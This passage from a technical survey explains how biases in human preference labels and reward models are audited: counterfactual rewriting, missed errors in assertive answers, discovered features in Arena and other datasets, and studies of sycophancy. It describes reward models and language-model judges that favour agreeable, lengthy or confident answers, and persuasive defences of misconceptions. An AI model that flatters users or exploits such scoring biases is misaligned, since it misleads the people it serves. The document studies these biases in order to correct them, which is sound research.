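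The same thing would happen with human judges. Suppose annotators don't care about lists, but the polish from rewriting raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.4. When the rewritten answers are compared with the originals, the versions with lists will win 60% of the time if the auditor added the lists, but 40% if the auditor removed them.

The RATE protocol (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) avoids this by never showing the original. The auditor has the language model add the feature and then remove it from the new version, and compares the two rewrites. If the original already has the feature, the model removes it first and then adds it back. For a reward model, the effect is the average difference in score between the rewrites with and without the feature. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice costs about $60, so human judgements account for nearly all the cost of an audit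 that uses them.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to several leading reward models and found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers gave. They suggest that the length bias reported for such models may result mostly from using the simple comparison.

The second rewrite removes side effects only if they are the same in both directions, which is plausible for typos but doubtful for length. A model told to lengthen an answer may add facts and examples, and one told to shorten it may drop them, so these changes add up instead of cancelling. The method also assumes that side effects simply add to the score, whatever the level of the feature. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite and that they judged it mainly by reading the results.

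Comparing some originals with their double rewrites is a useful check. Both should have the same amount of the feature, so any preference between them measures the effect of rewriting itself. Auditors should also report results separately for answers that originally had the feature and those that didn't, because adding a list to prose may affect preferences more than removing one.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

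The first well-known experiment of this kind predates RATE and used a cruder manipulation. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined what a single quality score captures. One group of annotators checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, and another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Most of the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers from four language models. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material counted for much less.

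Those weights depend on annotators noticing the errors, so the researchers tested whether an answer's style affected how well annotators noticed them. They put one of four hidden instructions before the prompt, asking for an answer that was cautious and uncertain, authoritative and persuasive, simple enough for a child, or complex and technical. Five models produced 1,500 answers across these four conditions and a fifth with no hidden instruction. Separate groups of annotators rated overall quality, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex the answers were.

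An instruction to sound authoritative might also change how many errors a model makes. The researchers therefore checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. These are the rates of factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction | Found by annotators | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
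| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Annotators reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in assertive ones. They considered the assertive answers the most accurate, although the researchers found them less accurate than the cautious ones. Annotators also under-reported misstatements of the prompt, by 6.0 points for cautious answers and 16.7 points for assertive ones. Complexity had no significant effect on how many factual errors annotators reported.

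The researchers describe their own checks as a useful estimate of the true error rates, though not a strictly unbiased one. They checked only 300 examples across five conditions, at most 60 for each, so the 24.6% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The gap between annotators and researchers was 17 points wider for assertive answers than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

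These answers were also not counterfactual pairs, because each instruction produced a whole new answer. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about the subject and explained ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under this instruction, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Some of the difference might come from the kinds of error in the answers rather than their tone.

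Later designs deal with this in two ways. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) randomly assigns a hedged, neutral or confident tone, independently of whether the text contains an error, so error rates should match across tones without rechecking. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) starts with neutral answers and has a language model add hedges or assertive phrases, using instructions designed to preserve the content and level of detail.

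Hosking and colleagues also found that people who had checked answers for errors gave quality ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who hadn't. This is a reason not to mention the tested feature in the instructions for such a test. When an answer belonged to a different prompt, annotators marked it as less factual as well as less relevant, although the instructions asked them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. This looks like the halo effect that may also have inflated the clinicians' rubric scores.

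Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), which could mean that people reward confidence or that better answers sound more confident. Among answers rated equal in quality, those from Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from the other models. Because the models also differed in other ways, the researchers call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

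### Five features, judged by people and models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) used double rewriting to compare people's choices with those of the models that stand in for them. It tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, using GPT-4o to rewrite the answers.

The tests of length, structure and jargon used 100 one-sentence questions from Arena. The sycophancy test used 100 generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness test used questions about research on language technology. Three people judged each pair of answers, with the option of a tie, and the majority decided. For most of the tests, the judges were online workers in the US and UK. For vagueness, the three judges were the study's own researchers, who knew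 what it was testing.

The models were four reward models trained on the Skywork collection of preference data, and three general language models asked to pick the better answer. The table compares the skew rates of people and of the reward models, which the researchers averaged:

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 89% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
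| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people |
| Vagueness | much lower than the models | about 61% |

People usually preferred the shorter version, while the reward models usually gave the longer one a higher score. The reward models showed almost no preference for or against jargon, although people disliked it. The general language models were worse on sycophancy, choosing the agreeable version around 75–85% of the time when people were evenly divided.

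A model can have a higher skew rate than people without overrating a feature. If lists added 0.4 to the log-odds of every human choice, people would pick them about 60% of the time. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would score the version with lists 0.4 higher in every pair. Its skew rate would be 100%, because its scores don't vary from one judgement to the next as people's choices do. This could explain why a model leans further than people in the same direction, but not the result for length, where the model leans the other way.

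The researchers also measured miscalibration, the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. It averaged 39.4% for the reward models. Miscalibration can be high even when skew rates match, because different choices on individual pairs can produce the same overall rate. On sycophancy, for example, people and reward models had similar skew rates but disagreed on 40.6% of pairs.

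Some of that disagreement arises because the human judges disagree with each other. The published agreement rates imply that all three judges made the same choice on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, and on 19 of 85 for sycophancy. Suppose every length pair were alike and each judge had a 39% chance of choosing the longer version, which would roughly match how often the majority chose it. The majorities of two separate three-judge panels would then differ on about 45% of pairs. Real pairs vary, so the true figure is probably lower, but a miscalibration rate is hard to interpret without a second human panel for comparison.

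### The training labels and the rewritten pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, the Skywork collection. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These rates may not reflect the preferences of ordinary annotators, because the collection combines several datasets, including one built to counter known biases.

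An auditor with only the existing labels would have reported a mild preference for jargon, because the answer with jargon won slightly more than half the time. In the rewritten pairs, it won about a fifth of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that jargon in ordinary data often comes with expert answers to technical questions, and people wanted the expertise. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable.

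Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, both measured on the rewritten pairs. The opposite signs matter more than the sizes. For length, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as in the experiment, so the labels don't obviously explain the reward models' preference for longer answers. A reward model's skew rate therefore can't replace testing the annotators.

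How much of each effect is due to style alone depends on the feature. In the study's example for length, the short answer is that exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress, and the long one adds new claims about cortisol and about 30 minutes a day being enough. Making an answer vaguer changes its content by definition, because the rewriter has to replace specific statements with general ones, so a preference for the specific version is a preference for content.

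The structure test is also uncertain because the published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing sycophancy, which is to take out agreeable language. This is probably a printing mistake, since both people and models chose the structured version nine times in ten, which would be odd if the two versions had the same layout. Anyone reusing the prompts would need a different instruction for removing structure.

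### How much 100 pairs can show

With 100 pairs, an observed skew rate of 60% has a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. It is compatible with no leaning at all and with a strong one:

| Pairs with a winner | 95% interval around an observed 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% |

The human results for length and jargon are far enough from 50% that sampling error alone is unlikely to explain them. The 33.7% for length is 30 of 89 pairs, with an interval of about 25% to 44%, and the 20.9% for jargon has an interval of about 14% to 30%. The even split on sycophancy is much less informative, because it is also consistent with a true rate of 40% or 60%. Averaging the four reward models doesn't reduce sampling error much, because all four scored the same 100 pairs.

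Weak preferences take far larger samples to detect. Arena's coefficient for length implies that when two otherwise equal answers differ by one unit on its length measure, the longer one wins 56% of the time. An auditor would need about 560 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of that size. If the auditor only wants to estimate the overall rate, one judgement on each of 300 pairs is better than three on each of 100. Repeated judgements on part of the sample are still worth collecting, because otherwise the auditor can't measure how much people disagree.

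### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used rewriting to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. The new pairs gave the reward models examples in which an answer with the feature is rejected. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the existing models on them. For structure and jargon, they also added ordinary examples from Arena.

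The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Feature | Skew rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

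Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's skew rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed. The improvement comes almost entirely from jargon and vagueness, the only two features for which the interval for miscalibration excludes zero.

The correction probably made the reward models slightly worse on structure and sycophancy. Their skew rate was already equal to people's on structure and below it on sycophancy, so lowering it moved them further from the human rate they should match. The method can only reduce a feature's score, so a developer has to measure the human skew rate before deciding whether to use it.

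Training on length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the skew rate for length from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting only one bias can redirect optimisation towards others that the reward model still has. The problem also extends beyond the older models in this study. *One Bias After Another*, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, found that biases concerning length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five high-quality reward models.

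A faulty rewrite does more damage in training than in an audit, because the reward model learns from it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a filter for faulty rewrites. A language model judge compares the chosen answer with the altered rejected answer, shown in random order. The filter keeps the pair only if the judge finds that the chosen answer is still better in substance and that only the altered answer has the feature.

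### Preferences that are not mistakes

People chose the structured version about 89% of the time, which seems reasonable because the questions were short, the content was supposed to be the same, and a list is often easier to scan. If the labels are meant to record what users like, the human skew rate is the correct target, and Bharadwaj and colleagues use it as theirs. A rate of 50% is the right target only for a feature that should make no difference to the people the labels represent.

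Whether a style preference is reasonable often depends on the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, uses a language model to write prompts that each describe a situation suited to only one of four differently styled answers, without naming the style. An auditor could similarly show annotators the same counterfactual pair, such as a list and a prose version of one answer, under two prompts, one from someone following instructions at a workbench and the other from someone who will read the text aloud at a funeral. Annotators who choose the list both times are probably following a habit. If they switch, their preference depends on the task, and a correction that lowers the score of every list would remove useful information about when lists fit. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier research in which two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on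 prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

A preference for a feature is harder to defend when the feature hides a fault. Someone may reasonably prefer the more confident of two equally accurate answers, but the annotators in the study by Hosking and colleagues were judging a factual question, and the answers' confident tone seems to have made their judgments less accurate. The planted-error test can distinguish a preference for confidence from a failure to notice errors if it compares confident and hedged versions of an answer instead of long and short ones.

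## Finding biases that nobody listed in advance

Regressions and rewriting experiments test only the features that an auditor thinks of. The style controls at Arena and Scale AI, for example, leave out vocabulary variety, which stood out on compar:IA. Annotators in Community Alignment tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability, a bias that few auditors would have thought to test for.

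Movva and colleagues designed What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF), published at the ICLR 2026 conference, to find such features in the data itself.

### From two answers to a named feature

WIMHF first uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. WIMHF then subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. The result encodes how the answers differ, but its individual numbers have no clear meaning.

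A sparse autoencoder makes the difference between two answers readable. This small neural network converts its input into a list of features, most of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the input from that list. Because it can use only a few features for each pair, training favors features that capture differences found across many pairs. Movva and colleagues allowed 32 features per dataset, about four of which were nonzero for a typical pair. A feature is positive when the first answer has more of some property and negative when the second does.

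A language model, GPT-5, then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". It repeats this with other pairs to produce five candidates. For each candidate, a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, marks which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs fits the description better. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. WIMHF keeps the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drops the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

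This is a low bar, because with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity across seven datasets was 0.33, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a feature. Still, about 20 of the 32 features passed on average, compared with about 5 when principal components, a standard way to summarise data, replaced the autoencoder.

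Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to the labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta)$$

Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is the value of feature *j*, ℓ<sub>Δ</sub> is the difference in word count, and α accounts for any preference for the answer shown first. Increasing the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning by e<sup>β<sub>j</sub></sup>. The researchers also report a change in win rate, which is the predicted win rate of the answer with more of the feature minus that of an equally long answer with less. Because they randomised the order of the answers, a change of +19 points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 59.5% of the time, not 69%.

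### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues call the properties in which paired answers differ "measurable preferences" and those that predict the label "expressed preferences". Labels can show a bias only on measurable preferences. Finding these requires no labels, so a developer can check whether the answers vary in the relevant properties before paying annotators.

Biases are also hard to detect when they involve rare differences between responses. Only 2% of response pairs in PRISM differ in whether they give substantive information about Israel and Palestine, so about 200 out of 10,000 labels would be relevant to that preference.

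The autoencoder keeps only the most common differences between answers, so answers may still differ in a property that is missing from its 32 features. Increasing the number of features to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described ones in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. The larger set did not predict labels any better on average, but an auditor looking for unexpected biases might still want it.

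### Opposite preferences in different datasets

These are some of the associations that the researchers found, with the share of pairs in which each feature is active:

| Dataset | The answer | Change in win rate (points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
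| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Has a neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so features don't match exactly across datasets. For a direct comparison, the researchers chose twelve general features and had GPT-5 mini mark them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, but in PRISM a dislike of that tone was the largest effect of all. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

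Reddit users and PRISM's annotators may not differ as much as these results suggest. The Reddit answers are comments by other users and the labels come from upvotes, whereas PRISM's annotators were encouraged to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, where a joke is riskier. But a developer who merges the datasets gets contradictory labels whatever the cause.

The description of the sustainability result is misleading without the pairs behind it. When the researchers read the pairs, they found answers that brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, one user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event and got advice to rent or buy second-hand. Rejecting that answer is reasonable, and hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model might learn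 to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

Community Alignment records who gave each label, so the researchers could also let a feature's effect vary between annotators. The preference for lists over prose varied most, and they estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture what drives the labels by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same data. They scored predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. On Arena, the features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over chance, but on HH-RLHF only 30%. The discovered features therefore miss most of the predictable pattern in the HH-RLHF labels, so finding no bias among them would be weak evidence that those labels are unbiased.

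Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. The gap is good evidence that the features are relevant, but the high rate for inactive features suggests that the features are broad or that the model accepted loose matches.

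Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 of the features, and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. They judged whether the descriptions were clear and worth exploring, not whether they were true of the data.

### Relabelling Arena's refusals

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had usually declined a toxic or sexual request and the other had complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in its accuracy on the other subjects, including mathematics and instruction following, were within the margin of error.

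The gain is 37 percentage points, but the retrained model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. The experiment does show that labels found using the feature were making the reward model less safe, which a correlation with votes could not show.

Those labels are probably an accurate record of what Arena's visitors wanted. Reversing them replaces the visitors' judgement with the developer's, which is acceptable under Coyne's extension model but not under the authority model. The choice also affects leaderboards. When the researchers recalculated Arena's ratings with the reversed labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50.

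### Preferences written as principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, took a different route, without an autoencoder. Constitutional AI trains a model with feedback based on a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem is to start with the labels and find the constitution *c*, of at most *n* principles, that best allows a language model *M* to reproduce them:

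$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\, p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* stands for the original labels and *p<sub>M</sub>(c)* for the model's choices under the constitution. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each principle to every pair, and the method discards principles relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones.

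The researchers tested this on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences, using 65 pairs to find principles and another 65 to check them. GPT-4o agreed with the original labels about as often with a constitution as without one. High agreement on ordinary labels is weak evidence for the principles, because the model already shares most of the preferences. In a more demanding test, the researchers reversed every label, and GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66% of the time with a constitution and 27% without one.

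Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's ten leading features per dataset. With length held constant, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant predictors, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. The comparison comes from WIMHF's own developers, but the two methods also differed in what they found. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preferences about refusals and Markdown on Arena, and tended to produce broad principles such as answering the question directly and specifically. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, 34 of WIMHF's features and 21 of Inverse Constitutional AI's remained significant, so each method found something the other had missed.

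Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that can use principles found this way, although their experiments mostly used a preset list of traits. A language model marks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the toolkit compares those marks with the human labels:

$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the model picks one answer as having more of the trait. When the order of answers is random, the kappa between the model's picks and the human labels equals the win rate of the answer with more of the trait minus the other answer's win rate, so kappa is roughly comparable with WIMHF's change in win rate.

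For refusals on Arena, Findeis and colleagues report a strength of −0.05. Multiplying WIMHF's −0.31 by the 16% of pairs it applies to gives the same number. The agreement is reassuring, but it also shows that a strong preference about a rare feature can look weak on the strength scale. For structured formatting, the toolkit gives 0.17 and the same multiplication gives 0.09, probably in part because the toolkit doesn't hold length constant.

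The toolkit is also useful for comparing sets of labels on the same answers. In MultiPref, the strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert labels, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's labels. An auditor who used GPT-4 Turbo as the reference standard would have missed that non-experts favored long answers more than experts did.

### Where discovery goes wrong

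All these associations are correlational, so the features may not cause the preferences. WIMHF's regression does not control for which model wrote each answer, so part of Arena's 19 points may reflect the strength of models that format heavily. The main results also come from testing each feature separately, so when features occur together, the same preference can be attributed to each of them.

Running many tests can also produce false findings. If an auditor tests 32 independent features at the usual 5% level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 81%. Movva and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Arena had 22 well-described features, so each needed a *p*-value below 0.0023, and seven passed. The correction doesn't account for an auditor who tries several settings or subsets of the data and reports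 the most interesting result.

The language models that describe the features have biases of their own. If GPT-5 mistakes a confident tone for expertise, GPT-5 mini may make the same mistake and confirm the description. Feedback Forensics has a similar weakness. It reports that Arena voters favour answers that are "more factually correct", with a strength of 0.11, but a language model labelled those answers, and style may have affected its labels as well as the votes. Findeis and colleagues checked whether their Gemini annotator treated Gemini models differently and found some effect, but not enough to change their comparisons of model families.

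WIMHF also can't separate style from correctness. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objective answers, such as mathematics and code, because correctness may dominate those labels and embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Open-ended answers contain factual errors too, and the method wouldn't detect a tendency among annotators to overlook them. The embeddings don't include the prompt either, so a feature can't distinguish a welcome mention of sustainability from an irrelevant one.

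### Confirming a feature on fresh data

A discovered feature is a hypothesis that must be tested on new pairs. Before looking at their labels, the auditor should settle the wording of the feature's description, the expected direction of the bias and the smallest effect that would matter. The new pairs should have different prompts and, if possible, different annotators from those used in the discovery. For at least a sample of these pairs, people who can't see the labels should then mark which answer has more of the feature, to check whether the language model identifies it correctly.

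If refusing answers win 34.5% of the time, as on Arena, about 80 pairs in which one answer is a refusal give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. A feature that changes the win rate by 5 points needs about 3,100 pairs. Auditors usually follow up the largest effects, and the largest estimates tend to be inflated by chance, so it is wise to plan for a smaller effect than the original estimate.

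If the association persists after controlling for length and model identity, the next step is to test it with counterfactual pairs. For sustainability, the auditor could add the same eco-friendly suggestion to answers about formal outfits and reducing household waste. If annotators reject it only in the outfit answers, they are penalising irrelevance. The labels would then need no correction, but the dataset would need more pairs in which sustainability is relevant.

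## Agreement with the user, where the reference changes the finding

Agreement with the user is welcome in some conversations and not in others. Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user who needed correction or qualification, so an auditor can't identify it without knowing whether the user's claim was sound. Two studies of the same public dataset, one without that information and one with it, reached different conclusions about what annotators reward.

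### The 2023 regression

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then predicted the labels from these comparisons with a Bayesian logistic regression, which assumes every effect is probably close to zero and moves its estimates away from zero only as far as the data support.

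The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen. The effects were modest, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

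The belief feature may rank high partly because of how the researchers built it. They combined two of GPT-4's comparisons, one for views the user stated and one for views the user implied, because the regression couldn't separate them reliably.

The wording of those comparisons is a bigger problem. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, a lentil curry matches their preferences better than a steak, and an annotator who chooses the curry isn't rewarding flattery. Including truthfulness in the regression helps with factual claims, to the extent that GPT-4 could recognise the truth, but not with tastes and opinions.

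An invented example shows what the average can hide. Suppose one answer is more agreeable than the other in each of 1,000 pairs, and the user is right in 900 of them. Two groups of annotators choose the agreeable answer this often:

| | User is right (900 pairs) | User is wrong (100 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 540 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 58% |
| Group B | 495 (55%) | 85 (85%) | 58% |

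Group A usually prefers a correction when the user is wrong, and group B hardly ever does. An auditor who doesn't know when the user was right would get 58% for both.

### A test in which the user is always wrong

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 misconceptions. For each one, a language model wrote one paragraph refuting the belief and 4,096 defending it as persuasively as possible. The researchers kept the defence that a reward model scored highest, and five annotators compared it with the refutation.

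The annotators usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, showed a similar pattern and scored the defence higher 45% of the time at the hardest level. It also scored the defence above a bare "I don't think that's right" for 95% of misconceptions. That result is weak evidence about agreement, because a detailed paragraph would probably score higher than a one-line reply whichever side it took.

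The annotators were judging responses to other people's beliefs, so the experiment doesn't measure a wish to be agreed with. They were also told not to look anything up. When they chose the defence, a false argument had probably persuaded them, which makes the result closer to the missed errors in confident answers than to flattery.

The reference standard may also exaggerate the decline at harder levels. The researchers defined difficulty as the probability Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true, so statements that were true or debatable would tend to be rated among the hardest. The hardest level includes the claims that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease and that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing", both of which a reasonable person could defend. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true.

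### Labelling the claim before judging the answer

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It also rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

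The gap in the next table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The last column, calculated from the published shares, leaves out ties:

| Dataset | More agreeable answer preferred | Equal | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap (points) | Wins for the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
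| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF and Arena differ only in how often the answers tied. When one answer agreed more with the user, annotators chose it at the same rate in both datasets.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then divided the pairs by the validity and subject of the claim. These are some of the gaps, in points:

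| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement appears where the user was right, and it nearly disappears when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In Arena, the preference is largest for invalid moral claims. The researchers conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

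The study gives no margins of error for these gaps and includes any group with more than 100 pairs. With about 100 pairs, the margin would be 10 to 15 points. Arena's gap of 23.4 would still be clearly above zero, although the researchers selected these rows from dozens of combinations. Community Alignment's gap of −2.3 would need more than 2,000 pairs to be distinguishable from chance. Its data therefore shows that annotators had no strong preference for agreement, but offers little evidence that they preferred to see invalid moral claims corrected.

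### How often the choice arises

The grader also flagged every answer that agreed with the user when it should have challenged them. Preferred answers were flagged only slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These differences look like good evidence against a serious bias.

However, in 80–87% of pairs, either both answers were flagged for inappropriate agreement or neither was. When only one was flagged, it won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. HH-RLHF's annotators therefore favoured inappropriate agreement almost as strongly as agreement in general. The 2.3-point gap is small mainly because they seldom had to choose between an answer that agreed inappropriately and one that didn't.

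Annotators also disliked answers that wrongly challenged the user. When only one of the two answers did this, it lost 74% of the time in Arena and 59% in HH-RLHF. So part of the general preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable dislike of mistaken corrections.

### Why both studies can be right

Both studies analysed HH-RLHF, the only dataset they share, and found that its annotators tend to prefer responses that agree with the user. Sharma and colleagues averaged this preference over sound and unsound claims, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured it separately for each.

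Each study also controlled for something the other left out. The 2023 regression compares answers that are alike in truthfulness, politeness and 20 other features, but has no information about whether the user deserved agreement. The 2026 gaps have that information but hold nothing else constant. A more agreeable answer might have won because it was clearer or, on Arena, because a stronger model wrote it. An auditor could combine the two approaches:

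$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\gamma a + \delta\, a w + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big)$$

Here *a* is the difference in agreement between the answers, *w* is 1 if the user's claim needs correcting and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the other features. The preference for agreement is γ when agreement is appropriate and γ + δ when it isn't. A regression without *w*, like the one from 2023, estimates roughly an average of the two, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

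The datasets also differ in ways that could explain their different gaps:

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's role | Crowd worker choosing as if they had written the request | User voting on answers to their own prompt | Annotator in a five-country study of values |
| Conversations with a moral or interpersonal claim | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Source of the answers | Anthropic's models | Usually two different models | One model, sampled to give contrasting answers |

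Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge replies differently depending on their role. Someone who asks Arena about their own quarrel with a landlord has a stake in the reply that a crowd worker playing the user doesn't have. This could explain why the gap for invalid moral claims is 23.4 points in Arena and only 3.4 in HH-RLHF.

Differences in the prompts are another possible explanation. Arena has the largest share of users who signal that they don't want to be contradicted, and the preference for agreement was generally stronger in their conversations. When Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5.

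Community Alignment gave annotators fewer chances to show a preference for agreement, because the answers they compared tied on agreement 70% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how the answers were sampled to be deliberately varied, but they still tied this often. Language doesn't explain the small gap, since it was also small (+0.7) in the English part of the dataset.

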